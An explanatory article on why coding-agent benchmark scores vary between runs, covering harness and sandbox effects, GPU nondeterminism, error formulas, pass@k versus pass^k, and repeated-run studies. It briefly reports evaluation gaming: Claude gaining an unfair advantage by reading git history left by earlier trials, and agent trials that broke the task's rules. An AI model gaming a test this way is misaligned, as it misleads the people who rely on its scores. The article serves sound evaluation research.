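# Why benchmark results for AI coding agents and their tools are hard to reproduce

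## How a coding agent is tested and where its score comes from

A coding agent is a language model combined with a program that lets the model read files, run commands and change code. This program, called the *harness* (many papers say "scaffold"), determines what text the model sees, which tools it can call and when the work stops. Researchers compare agents on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of programming tasks, each with an automatic check, and report the *pass rate*, the share of attempts that succeed. Companies publish pass rates in model announcements, and researchers use them to argue that a new model, prompt or tool is an improvement, often based on a difference of two or three percentage points.

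Other people often fail to reproduce a coding agent's benchmark score, partly because the score depends on more than the model. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines evaluating "an agent" as evaluating the harness and the model together. The score also depends on the computer the agent works on, the choice of tasks, and luck. A *trial* is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a *run* is one pass through a whole benchmark, with one trial per task.

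### Two common benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as an issue, such as a bug report or feature request, that someone posted on the code-hosting site GitHub and the project's maintainers later resolved. OpenAI selected the 500 from a larger benchmark, SWE-bench, working with its authors. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% of those, mainly because their descriptions were vague or their tests could reject a valid solution.

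Merrill and Shaw released Terminal-Bench 2.0 in November 2025 (*Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*). Its 89 tasks are done at a command line and include compiling software, training a model, and configuring a system. Each task has a written instruction, a container to work in, a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows one valid approach (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026).

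Both sets became outdated quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, because of faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. Vals AI, an independent testing firm, has archived its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, where the top score is 97.0%. Terminal-Bench is now at version 4.1, and the best agent scores 71.2% on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a data company that contributes tasks.

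### One trial from start to finish

The SWE-bench Verified task django-9296 comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's Paginator class splits a long list into pages, and the task is to add a way to loop over those pages directly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave this task to the same agent several times. The agent was the open model Qwen3-32B running in nano-agent, a small harness they built.

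A trial begins with the *sandbox*, an isolated container or virtual machine. It holds Django's code from before the maintainers' fix and the packages that version needs. Evaluators already make choices at this stage. Epoch AI, a research group, describes its own procedure in *SWE-bench Verified*. It deletes the later history of each repository, where an agent could look up the human solution, and blocks network access. It also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. A Terminal-Bench task also comes with a settings file. The sample file in the documentation of Harbor, the program that runs the benchmark, specifies one processor, 2,048 megabytes of memory and 120 seconds for the agent's work.

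The harness then sends the model a first message with the issue text, a description of the tools and perhaps a few rules. The model replies with some reasoning and a *tool call*, for instance a command that searches the code for "class Paginator". The harness runs the command in the sandbox, adds the model's reply and the command's output to the conversation, and sends it all back for the model to choose its next call. Harnesses like the one Bjarnason and colleagues used never shorten the conversation, so whatever happens early is part of the model's input for every later decision. The 60,000 trials in their study contain 1.88 million tool calls, about 31 per trial.

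The loop ends when the model submits its work or hits a limit. Epoch AI limits *tokens*, the words and word fragments that models read and write and that companies charge for. An agent that goes past two million new tokens must submit its code as it stands. Terminal-Bench limits time instead, so a slow computer or a slow connection to the model uses up some of the agent's time even if it makes the same decisions.

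The *verifier* comes last. It is the set of tests or the script that decides whether the agent solved the task. A SWE-bench task has two groups of tests, and the agent sees neither. Tests in the first group failed on the old code and must now pass, as evidence that the issue is fixed. Tests in the second group passed on the old code and must still pass, as evidence that the agent broke nothing else. If any test in either group fails, the whole trial fails. The score of a run is the fraction of its 500 trials that passed.

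On django-9296 the agent failed one trial and passed another, and the researchers had changed nothing in between.

### Where the outcome can change

Bjarnason and colleagues found where the two trials first differed. The model's first 93 tokens were identical, but at the 94th, one trial continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the first trial, the agent then looked inside one file, whose location the model had assumed, and eventually inserted the new method in the wrong place, breaking the file's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the surrounding code, and found the right place.

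A language model normally draws each token at random from a list of candidates with different probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often it draws less likely ones. These two trials ran at temperature 0, where the model always takes the likeliest token and repeated trials should in theory be identical. In practice, the probabilities vary slightly between trials. Computers round off decimal numbers, the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, and that order depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. If two candidates are nearly tied, a rounding error is enough to change which one the model picks, and the trials then diverge further as each call and its output affect the next call.

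Chance can enter at every model call, then. The machine and the harness come in at other steps too:

| Step | Chance | Machine and model service | Harness and test design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the sandbox | | Memory and processor limits, leftover files, outdated packages | Which tasks the evaluator leaves out |
| Model call | Random draws, rounding | Refused requests, answers cut short | Wording of the prompt, temperature |
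| Tool call and output | Timing of processes | Killed processes, changed websites | Which tools exist, how much output the model sees |
| End of the loop | | Slow machines that use up the time limit | Size of the time or token limit |
| Verifier | Tests that pass only sometimes | Faults that fail a correct solution | Tests that demand unstated details |

Some effects of the test environment and harness on an agent's score are easy to underrate. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the git history left by earlier trials. Merrill and Shaw describe a task in the first Terminal-Bench that required downloading a YouTube video. A solution could work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. Failures of the test system itself, such as a killed container, are called *infrastructure errors*. If the evaluator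 counts them as ordinary failures, they lower the agent's score even though the agent gave no wrong answer. A single sentence in the harness's prompt can also matter. Epoch AI's prompt tells the model not to change the tests, because a model without that instruction might sensibly reorganise the code, rename a method, and then fail the original tests.

The verifier can also be consistently wrong. In one SWE-bench Verified task, pylint-4551, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix fails unless the agent happens to choose it or remembers it. When OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, it found similarly serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. The leader on Vals AI's list fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 that OpenAI's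 reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. Memory of the published solutions is one likely explanation, though newer models may also have become better at guessing what hidden tests require.

Since Terminal-Bench 4.0, the benchmark's update policy has depended on which part of a trial a change affects. If the instructions, tools or computing resources change, everyone must rerun the trials. If only the verifier changes, the saved work just has to be graded again, and if only the documentation changes, old results remain valid.

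A test that grades only a model's text has far fewer sources of variation than an agent test. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, the evaluator inserts each question and its four answers into a template, the model writes one reply, and a short script extracts the letter. There is no sandbox or tool output, and there are no later steps in which an early mistake could compound. The score can still vary with the prompt wording, the temperature and the service that hosts the model. Even this simple test is noisy: when Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with one open model, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap that was not statistically significant with so few questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) points out that when the answer is a single token, evaluators can avoid the randomness of sampling by using the probability that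 the model assigns to the correct letter. They can't do this for an agent, so they have to repeat the trial to estimate how likely thirty tool calls in a row are to end in a working patch.

### How precise a pass rate is

The usual measure of precision is the *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured average and the value that unlimited data would give. For n independent trials with pass rate p it is

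√( p(1 − p) / n ).

With 500 trials and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is the square root of 0.25/500, about 0.022 or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so a reported 50% is compatible with a true pass rate from roughly 45.6% to 54.4%. Halving this margin requires four times as many trials. The margin is much wider for a benchmark as small as Terminal-Bench.

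"The value that unlimited data would give" is ambiguous, however. It could be the average after endless repetitions of the same 500 tasks, or the average over an endless supply of *other* tasks of the same kind. Somebody who wants to check a published score cares about the first. Somebody choosing an agent for their own code cares about the second, since their bugs are not in the benchmark. Miller treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool and splits the uncertainty accordingly. Let there be N tasks with m trials each, and let pᵢ be the agent's probability of solving task i in one attempt. Then

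variance of the score = Var(pᵢ)/N + mean[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(N·m),

and the standard error is the square root of the whole.

The first term comes from the choice of tasks, and Var(pᵢ) measures how much they differ in difficulty for this agent. If the agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, a different sample could easily contain more of the easy ones. The second term comes from luck within each task. The product pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is zero for a task the agent always or never solves, and largest, at 0.25, for a task it solves half the time. Only this term depends on m, so running more trials per task reduces the variation from luck but not from the choice of tasks.

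With one trial per task, the two terms add up to the simple formula, p(1 − p)/N, where p is the average of the pᵢ. The 2.2 points can therefore combine luck from run to run and variation from the choice of tasks in any proportion. If all 500 tasks are coin flips for an agent, all of the 2.2 points comes from luck, and the agent's score will vary by about that much from run to run. An agent that always solves the same 250 tasks and never the other 250 scores exactly 50% every time, but on 500 fresh tasks its score could differ just as much as the first agent's.

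Real agents fall somewhere between. Miller works through a case in which the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that Var(pᵢ) is 1/12 and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 1/6. For 500 tasks the formula then gives:

| Trials per task | Spread on the same 500 tasks (points) | Standard error for tasks of this kind (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
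| 10 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.3 |

The middle column answers the first question and the right-hand column the second. Running each task ten times cuts the run-to-run spread by two thirds but the full standard error by only a bit more than a third, and more trials can't bring the standard error below 1.3 points. With 1,000 trials, running 1,000 tasks once each gives a smaller standard error (1.6 points) than running 500 tasks twice (1.8), but another 500 good tasks are usually hard to find. Assuming an even spread probably overstates the effect of luck a little, because the run-to-run spreads that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified lie between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

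Miller advises against lowering the temperature to shrink the middle column. In a simple true-or-false test, doing so makes a model always right on a question it would have answered correctly 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it would have answered correctly 40% of the time. This moves variance from the second term to the first, where repeated runs cannot reduce it. In Miller's example, Var(pᵢ) triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

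The formula also relies on assumptions that coding benchmarks don't fully meet. The tasks were not drawn at random from a pool. SWE-bench Verified comes from just 12 projects, and an agent that handles Django well will tend to do well on many Django tasks. Miller found that accounting for such clusters made the standard error about three times as large on one reading test, where many questions share a passage. The correction for SWE-bench could be much smaller, but it would probably also increase the standard error. The trials may not be independent either. Anthropic notes that if several fail because one machine ran out of memory, they no longer count as separate evidence.

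A more basic limit is that pᵢ depends on the whole setup. It is the chance that this model, in this harness, on this machine, within this time limit, satisfies this verifier. If the sandbox has less memory, some of the pᵢ fall. An evaluator who repeats the benchmark a hundred times in that sandbox may get a very small standard error, but evaluators whose machines have more memory may still not be able to reproduce the score.

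### Two meanings of "reproduce"

Reproducing a result can mean getting the same number or reaching the same conclusion, and either can happen without the other. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on a version with repaired tasks. Scores were up to 12 points higher on the repaired version, but the order of the agents barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Anyone using the old scores only to choose between agents would mostly have made the same choices with the new ones.

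A score can replicate even when the ranking of two agents does not, and this is harder to notice. Suppose one agent would average 50% on SWE-bench Verified over many runs and another 51%, and that single runs of each vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the middle of the range that Bjarnason and colleagues observed. Most repeat runs will land within two points of the agent's average, which most readers would accept as a successful replication. But the difference between one run of each agent has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, twice the real gap, so the weaker agent scores higher in nearly one comparison in three.

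## The same agents run ten times on SWE-bench Verified

The standard deviation of 1.5 points in that example comes from an experiment Bjarnason and colleagues published in February 2026. Most researchers run an agent on a benchmark once and report the share of tasks it solved. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times with the same settings and compared the ten scores.

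The three models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized general model. DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B after further training as a coding agent. Devstral-2, from the French company Mistral, has nearly four times as many parameters as the other two and was among the strongest open models on this benchmark. The team ran each model in two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. The team wrote nano-agent, so none of the models can have been trained in it, whereas DeepSWE-preview's developers trained that model in R2E-Gym. The team ran each of the six resulting agents at the temperature that its model's developers recommend and again at temperature 0. That makes 12 setups, 120 runs and 60,000 trials.

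The table gives the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the ten scores, and the range, which is the best run minus the worst.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent: mean (%) | SD (points) | Range (points) | R2E-Gym: mean (%) | SD (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 34.4 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
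| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 34.9 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 35.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 |

Devstral-2 in nano-agent has the widest range. At temperature 0, its worst run solved 60.6% of the tasks and its best solved 66.6%, and a paper based on a single run could have reported either score. Two runs picked at random usually differ by much less, because a range grows with the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they differ by 1.7 points on average, which is not far below the two or three points that papers often present as an improvement.

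These standard deviations are rough, since ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. But Bjarnason and colleagues cite a similar figure, a median of 1.2 points, from Shen and colleagues' 2026 experiments on the same benchmark. The standard deviation was larger with R2E-Gym than with nano-agent in all six comparisons, so the noise seems to depend on the harness as well as the model. One possible reason is that R2E-Gym stops an agent after 100 tool calls, while nano-agent allows 500. The lower limit could cause some slow runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

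### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

Setting the temperature to 0 to make results more repeatable didn't help in this experiment. The standard deviation rose in four of the six comparisons and stayed the same in the other two, although no single rise is large enough to rule out chance.

The cause is the rounding mentioned in the previous section. If a computer keeps only three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. What gets lost depends on the order of the steps. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, 2025) added up eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

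A model's token probabilities depend on a huge number of such sums. Thinking Machines found that the usual explanation for the changing order is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, a graphics processor (GPU) divides the work among many cores and adds their partial results in whatever order the cores finish. But the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave exactly the same answer every time, and the calculations behind a model's next token normally contain no step that depends on which core finishes first.

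The order of the additions does depend on how many other requests the server is handling, because servers process several requests together as a *batch*. With a large batch, each core can compute one request's entire sum. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a long sum among several cores and combine the parts. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of the result. An agent's output can therefore depend on other users' requests to the same server. This applies directly to Devstral-2, which ran on Mistral's own service. The other two models ran on the researchers' GPUs, where the rest of the batch was presumably other trials from the same experiment.

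Thinking Machines sent a Qwen3 model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 responses. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Hardware has a similar effect. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that the outputs at temperature 0 differed between them. Calculating in 32-bit instead of 16-bit formats reduced the differences considerably. Without that precaution, repeating a temperature-0 run on another kind of GPU may not give the original output, even if the server is handling no other requests.

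Thinking Machines removed this source of variation by rewriting the relevant routines so that the order of additions is the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, the modified server took 42 seconds to do work that normally takes 26. But evaluators can make this change only on servers they control, and an agent's tools may still behave differently from one trial to the next.

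Removing the randomness would also make the score repeatable but no better as an estimate of how good the agent is, because the luck on each task would be fixed instead of averaging out. Miller makes the same objection to lowering the temperature.

Setting the temperature to 0 can change which model scores higher. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's mean from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's hardly changed. At the recommended temperatures in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B, the model it started from, by 10.5 points. At temperature 0 it lost by 3.1 points, far more than chance would produce with ten runs each. Someone who chose temperature 0 for reproducibility would conclude that the extra training had made the model worse, and would reach the same conclusion each time they repeated the experiment.

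### How one token leads to a different patch

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where trials of the same task first differ. At the recommended temperature, the median position is the 5th token for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent and the 9th for Qwen3-32B. At temperature 0, the medians are later, at the 56th and 32nd tokens, but still typically within the first 1% of the trial.

An early difference in wording matters only if it changes what the model does next, as it did in django-9296, the Paginator task from the previous section. After writing "Let me search" at token 94, the model searched one file, whose location it had guessed; after writing "Let me check" instead, it searched a whole directory. The two searches returned different text, so from then on the model was responding to different inputs.

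In the first trial, the agent guessed the right file, but it seems to have lacked the surrounding code that it read in the second trial before deciding where the new method belonged.

However, a single pair of trials can't show that the word "search" caused the failure, because the agent made many later decisions in both trials, and any of them could have gone wrong. Testing this would require restarting the agent many times from each wording and comparing the pass rates.

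The same caution applies to the researchers' argument that longer tasks will vary more because early differences have more time to grow. They measured how soon trials split, not how the spread of scores changes with task length. The spread is also limited because each trial ends in a pass or a fail. With 500 independent trials, the standard deviation of a run's score can't exceed 2.2 percentage points, however long the trials are, and some of the setups in the table are already close to that limit.

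### Solved at least once, solved every time

A mean pass rate of 34% could belong to an agent that solves the same third of the tasks in every run or to one that solves a different third each time. Two other measures help to tell these apart. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If an evaluator has m trials for each of N tasks, and cᵢ of the trials on task i succeeded, the estimates are

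pass@k = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ 1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k) ]

pass^k = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k) ],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The denominator counts all possible sets of k trials. C(m − cᵢ, k) counts the sets that contain only failures, and C(cᵢ, k) those that contain only successes.

If the agent solved a task in 8 of 10 trials and k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five trials. Every set of five includes at least one success, because only two trials failed, so the task counts as 1 in pass@5. Only 56 of the sets consist entirely of successes, so the task counts as 56/252, or 0.22, in pass^5. With k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary pass rate.

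At temperature 1.0, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solves 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. This means it solves 37.4% of the tasks in some of the five attempts but not others. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% all five times. So the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty, and much of the luck comes from those the agent solves in only some attempts. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the three figures are 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%, so a smaller share of tasks, 27.1%, has mixed results.

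Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 gains the most from retrying, rising 24.9 points from 35.4% for a single attempt to 60.3% for pass@5. That almost matches the same model's single-attempt score in nano-agent. R2E-Gym seems to make Devstral-2 unreliable on tasks it can solve, though I wouldn't extend this interpretation to other models.

pass@5 is useful only to somebody who can tell which of the five patches is correct. On a benchmark the hidden tests do that, whereas a developer needs tests of their own or a careful review. For an agent that works unattended, pass^5 is closer to what matters. Mixing the two up can make a weak agent look strong: DeepSWE-preview's 52.9% for any of five attempts is higher than Devstral-2's 49.1% for all five.

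### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher changes an agent's prompt, runs the old and new versions once each, and sees the score rise from 31% to 33%. The previous section gave a standard deviation of 2.1 points for such a difference, so a gain of two points or more would occur about one time in six even if the new prompt had no effect.

More runs make such accidents rarer. To calculate how many are needed, let s be the standard deviation of single runs, d the real difference between the two versions, and n the number of runs of each. The mean of n runs has variance s²/n, so the difference between two such means has variance 2s²/n and standard deviation s√(2/n).

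Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which happens in only 5% of experiments when there is no real difference. But measured differences scatter around d, so if d lay exactly on that threshold, half of all experiments would miss it. The chance of detecting a real difference is the *statistical power*, and the customary target is 80%. To reach it, d has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold:

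d = (1.96 + 0.84) · s · √(2/n).

Solving for n gives

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / d².

With s = 1.5 and d = 2 the result is 8.8, so the researcher needs nine runs of each version. With d = 1 it is 35.3, so 36 runs. These are the numbers that Bjarnason and colleagues print, and the formula also reproduces their figures for the smallest and largest standard deviations in the experiment:

| Real difference (points) | Runs of each agent, s = 0.7 | Runs of each agent, s = 1.5 | Runs of each agent, s = 1.8 |
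|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Nine runs of each of two versions come to 9,000 trials, and 36 runs of each come to 36,000. A later section gives the cost. By the same formula, one run of each version can reliably detect only differences of about six points or more when s is 1.5.

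The smallest entries in the table are too low, because the formula assumes that the researcher knows s. With only two runs of each version, the researcher has to estimate s from four scores, and the threshold rises from 1.96 to 4.3. At nine runs, the correction adds only about one run. The formula also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, and 11 of the 12 setups passed a test for this. The exception, DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at temperature 1.0, had a run of 28.8%, well below its mean of 31.4%.

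The researchers recommend running each task several times, doing a power calculation, and reporting pass@k and pass^k alongside the pass rate. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) adopts all three recommendations.

A more serious limit is that s measures only how much scores vary between runs on the same 500 tasks. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym averaged 34.4% over ten runs, with a standard error of 0.5 points for these tasks. As an estimate of performance on other tasks of this kind, that mean has a standard error of about 1.6 points by the variance formula from the previous section, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 1.5.

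*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit for 16 models on 99 programming puzzles, with five attempts per puzzle under each of two prompts. The models wrote a single reply without using tools. On average, about 80% of the puzzles came out the same way all five times, so repetition could remove little random variation. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by 14%. The same calculation gives about 14% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent and 29% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, where only 63% of the tasks come out the same way in five runs.

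When two versions of an agent run on the same tasks, some of this uncertainty cancels because the same tasks tend to be hard for both, but some remains. If a new prompt helps on Django tasks and hurts on others, 36 runs will measure its benefit on SWE-bench Verified quite precisely, but the prompt could still make the agent worse for a company whose code looks nothing like Django.

### Whether stronger agents vary less

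The highest mean in the experiment is 64%, far below the top score of 97% on Vals AI's list. Both harnesses also keep the whole conversation, whereas many harnesses in everyday use *compact* it, replacing the earlier part with a summary when it gets long. The experiment doesn't show how compaction affects the spread.

Higher scores have less room to vary by chance. The ceiling is 2.2 points at a pass rate of 50%, 1.8 at 80% and 0.8 at 97%. The one five-run measurement near 80% had a standard deviation of 0.37 points, well under its ceiling. It comes from *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a system that lets agents search a project's past code changes. With the model MiniMax M2.5, the five full runs scored between 79.6% and 80.6%.

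Part of this steadiness may come from the system's design. Two agents each write a patch and a third chooses between them, so the system can still solve a task when one agent writes a bad patch. Five runs are also too few to measure the spread precisely. They are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1 points, and Devstral-2's standard deviation in nano-agent was at the upper end of that range. *SWE-Edit* (2026), which tests a different way for agents to edit files, reports exactly the same score, 72.0%, in three runs. The agent may have solved different tasks each time, and getting three equal scores would take some luck even with a small spread.

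Still, one would expect a smaller spread if most of the tasks are either easy or impossible for strong agents. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the ten best entries on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which score up to 79.2%. All ten solved 285 of the tasks, all ten failed 51, and they differed on the other 164. Agreement between different agents is only indirect evidence about repeated runs of one agent, but if all ten solved a task, each would probably solve it again.

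If that is the reason, the variation should return when the tasks are hard enough. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 16 Java scenarios, each paired separately with a neutral and an impolite simulated user. Of the 32 combinations, the model passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but that score averages the pass rate with five grades from a judge model. Based on the counts for each combination, the pass rate alone should vary by about six points from run to run.

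Better models don't always vary less between runs, either. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) had seven commercial models build web applications in three runs each, scored from 0 to 1. The best model, Claude Fable 5, had a standard deviation of 0.004, and the weakest, GPT 5.6 Luna, had a standard deviation of 0.043. The five models in between followed no clear order. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5, the second weakest, varied less than Claude Opus 4.8.

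Even a small spread can be large compared with the effect being measured. Yin and colleagues report that their full system beats the harness it builds on by 3.4 points, which is hard to attribute to chance even though they ran the baseline only once. They also report that the graph linking past code changes adds 0.8 points, based on one run with it and one without. If each version's score has a standard deviation of 0.37 points, that gain is only about 1.5 standard deviations of the difference, and by the power formula, detecting it would take at least four runs of each version.

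## One machine-learning task repeated 52 times per agent

A team that uses a coding agent on its own work usually has one task, not 500, and wants to know how much it can learn from a single attempt. Eduardo Ariño de la Rubia and Szilard Pafka studied this question in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (September 2026) by giving agents the same machine-learning task 584 times. Each trial gets a score on a continuous scale instead of a pass or a fail, so the results also show how much successful attempts differ in quality.

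### The task and the three studies

The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, based on eight fields such as the carrier, the route and the departure time. The program trains its model with XGBoost, a library that combines many small decision trees. The agent must improve the predictions by editing the training code. It gets 100,000 flights from 2005 for training and another 100,000 from 2006, the *evaluation set*, to check its progress. After the trial, the researchers score the delivered program on the *holdout*, a million other flights from 2006 that no agent sees.

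The score is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The starting program scores 0.7148. Because the holdout has so many flights, the standard error from scoring is only about 0.0005. Retraining the same program changes its score by about 0.0002. A difference of 0.01 between two trials therefore comes almost entirely from differences in the programs the agents wrote.

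Each trial ran in its own container with four processor cores. The agent could run 40 experiments and use 18,000 seconds of processor time.

In the first study, the researchers ran six harnesses on six *endpoints* (the addresses at which hosting companies offer a model), mostly three times per combination, for a total of 116 trials. In the second, they ran three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and repeated each of the six combinations 52 times, for a total of 312 trials. The third added 156 trials of the same three harnesses with the larger model GLM-5.3.

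### Too much spread to rank the agents

These are the results of the second study. The means, standard deviations and best scores leave out ten trials that broke the task's rules.

| Agent | Mean AUC | SD | Best | Rule-breaking trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0.7597 | 0 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 0.7590 | 5 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 0.7596 | 1 |
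| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0.7578 | 0 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 0.7663 | 3 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 0.7695 | 1 |

Every trial that followed the rules improved on the starting program, but one trial per agent was not enough to tell the agents apart. The median agent's results had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst agents' means. That gap is partly due to chance. A mean of 52 trials has a standard error of about 0.0015, so six equally good agents would typically show a gap of about 0.004.

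Within each agent, trials that used more processor time tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.55). All 95 trials that used less than a quarter of the budget still ran all 40 experiments, but with methods that needed less computation, so their low use wasn't a result of giving up early. The correlation doesn't prove that forcing an agent to compute more would help, since an agent may also continue because its search is going well.

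Suppose a team runs pi and OpenCode three times each with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. The two agents' long-run means differ by 0.0053, the widest gap between two harnesses on the same model in the second study. The difference between two three-trial averages has a standard deviation of about 0.009, so OpenCode, the weaker agent, would come out ahead more than a quarter of the time. Across all such pairs, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the weaker agent led in 28 to 44% of the possible three-trial comparisons.

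By the power formula from the previous section, detecting the widest gap between harnesses would take about 39 trials of each harness with GLM-5.3 and 113 with GLM-5.3 Flash. Detecting the smaller gap of 0.0021 between Hermes and OpenCode with GLM-5.3 Flash would take nearly 400 trials of each. With 52 trials per agent, the experiment can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.006 or more, so it can't fully rank its three harnesses.

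### Choosing a good result takes fewer attempts

A team that only wants a good flight-delay model doesn't need to know which agent is best on average. It can run one agent several times, reject any result that breaks the rules, and keep the one that scores best on the evaluation set. The researchers calculated from the second study's trials what AUC this policy would deliver on the holdout:

| Attempts | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
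|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7220 | 0.7412 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7355 | 0.7493 | 0.7641 |
| 5 | 0.7409 | 0.7526 | 0.7645 |
| 10 | 0.7460 | 0.7548 | 0.7663 |

Making three attempts instead of one raises the median by 0.0081, almost as much as the gap between the highest and lowest of the six agents' means. At list prices, three attempts cost roughly $2 and ten cost $8. Extra attempts mainly protect against a bad one. Going from one attempt to ten raises the 5th percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076.

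The more the attempts differ, the more the team gains by picking the best. The best of three attempts has an even chance of landing above the 79th percentile of single attempts, because 0.79 cubed is about 0.5. In a ranking, however, the same variation is noise that hides the gap between two averages. Averaging three trials instead of relying on one reduces this noise by 42%, which is far too little when the gap is half a standard deviation or less.

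As with pass@5, the gain depends on identifying the best attempt. That was easy here because the trials ranked almost identically on the evaluation set and the holdout, with a correlation of 0.99.

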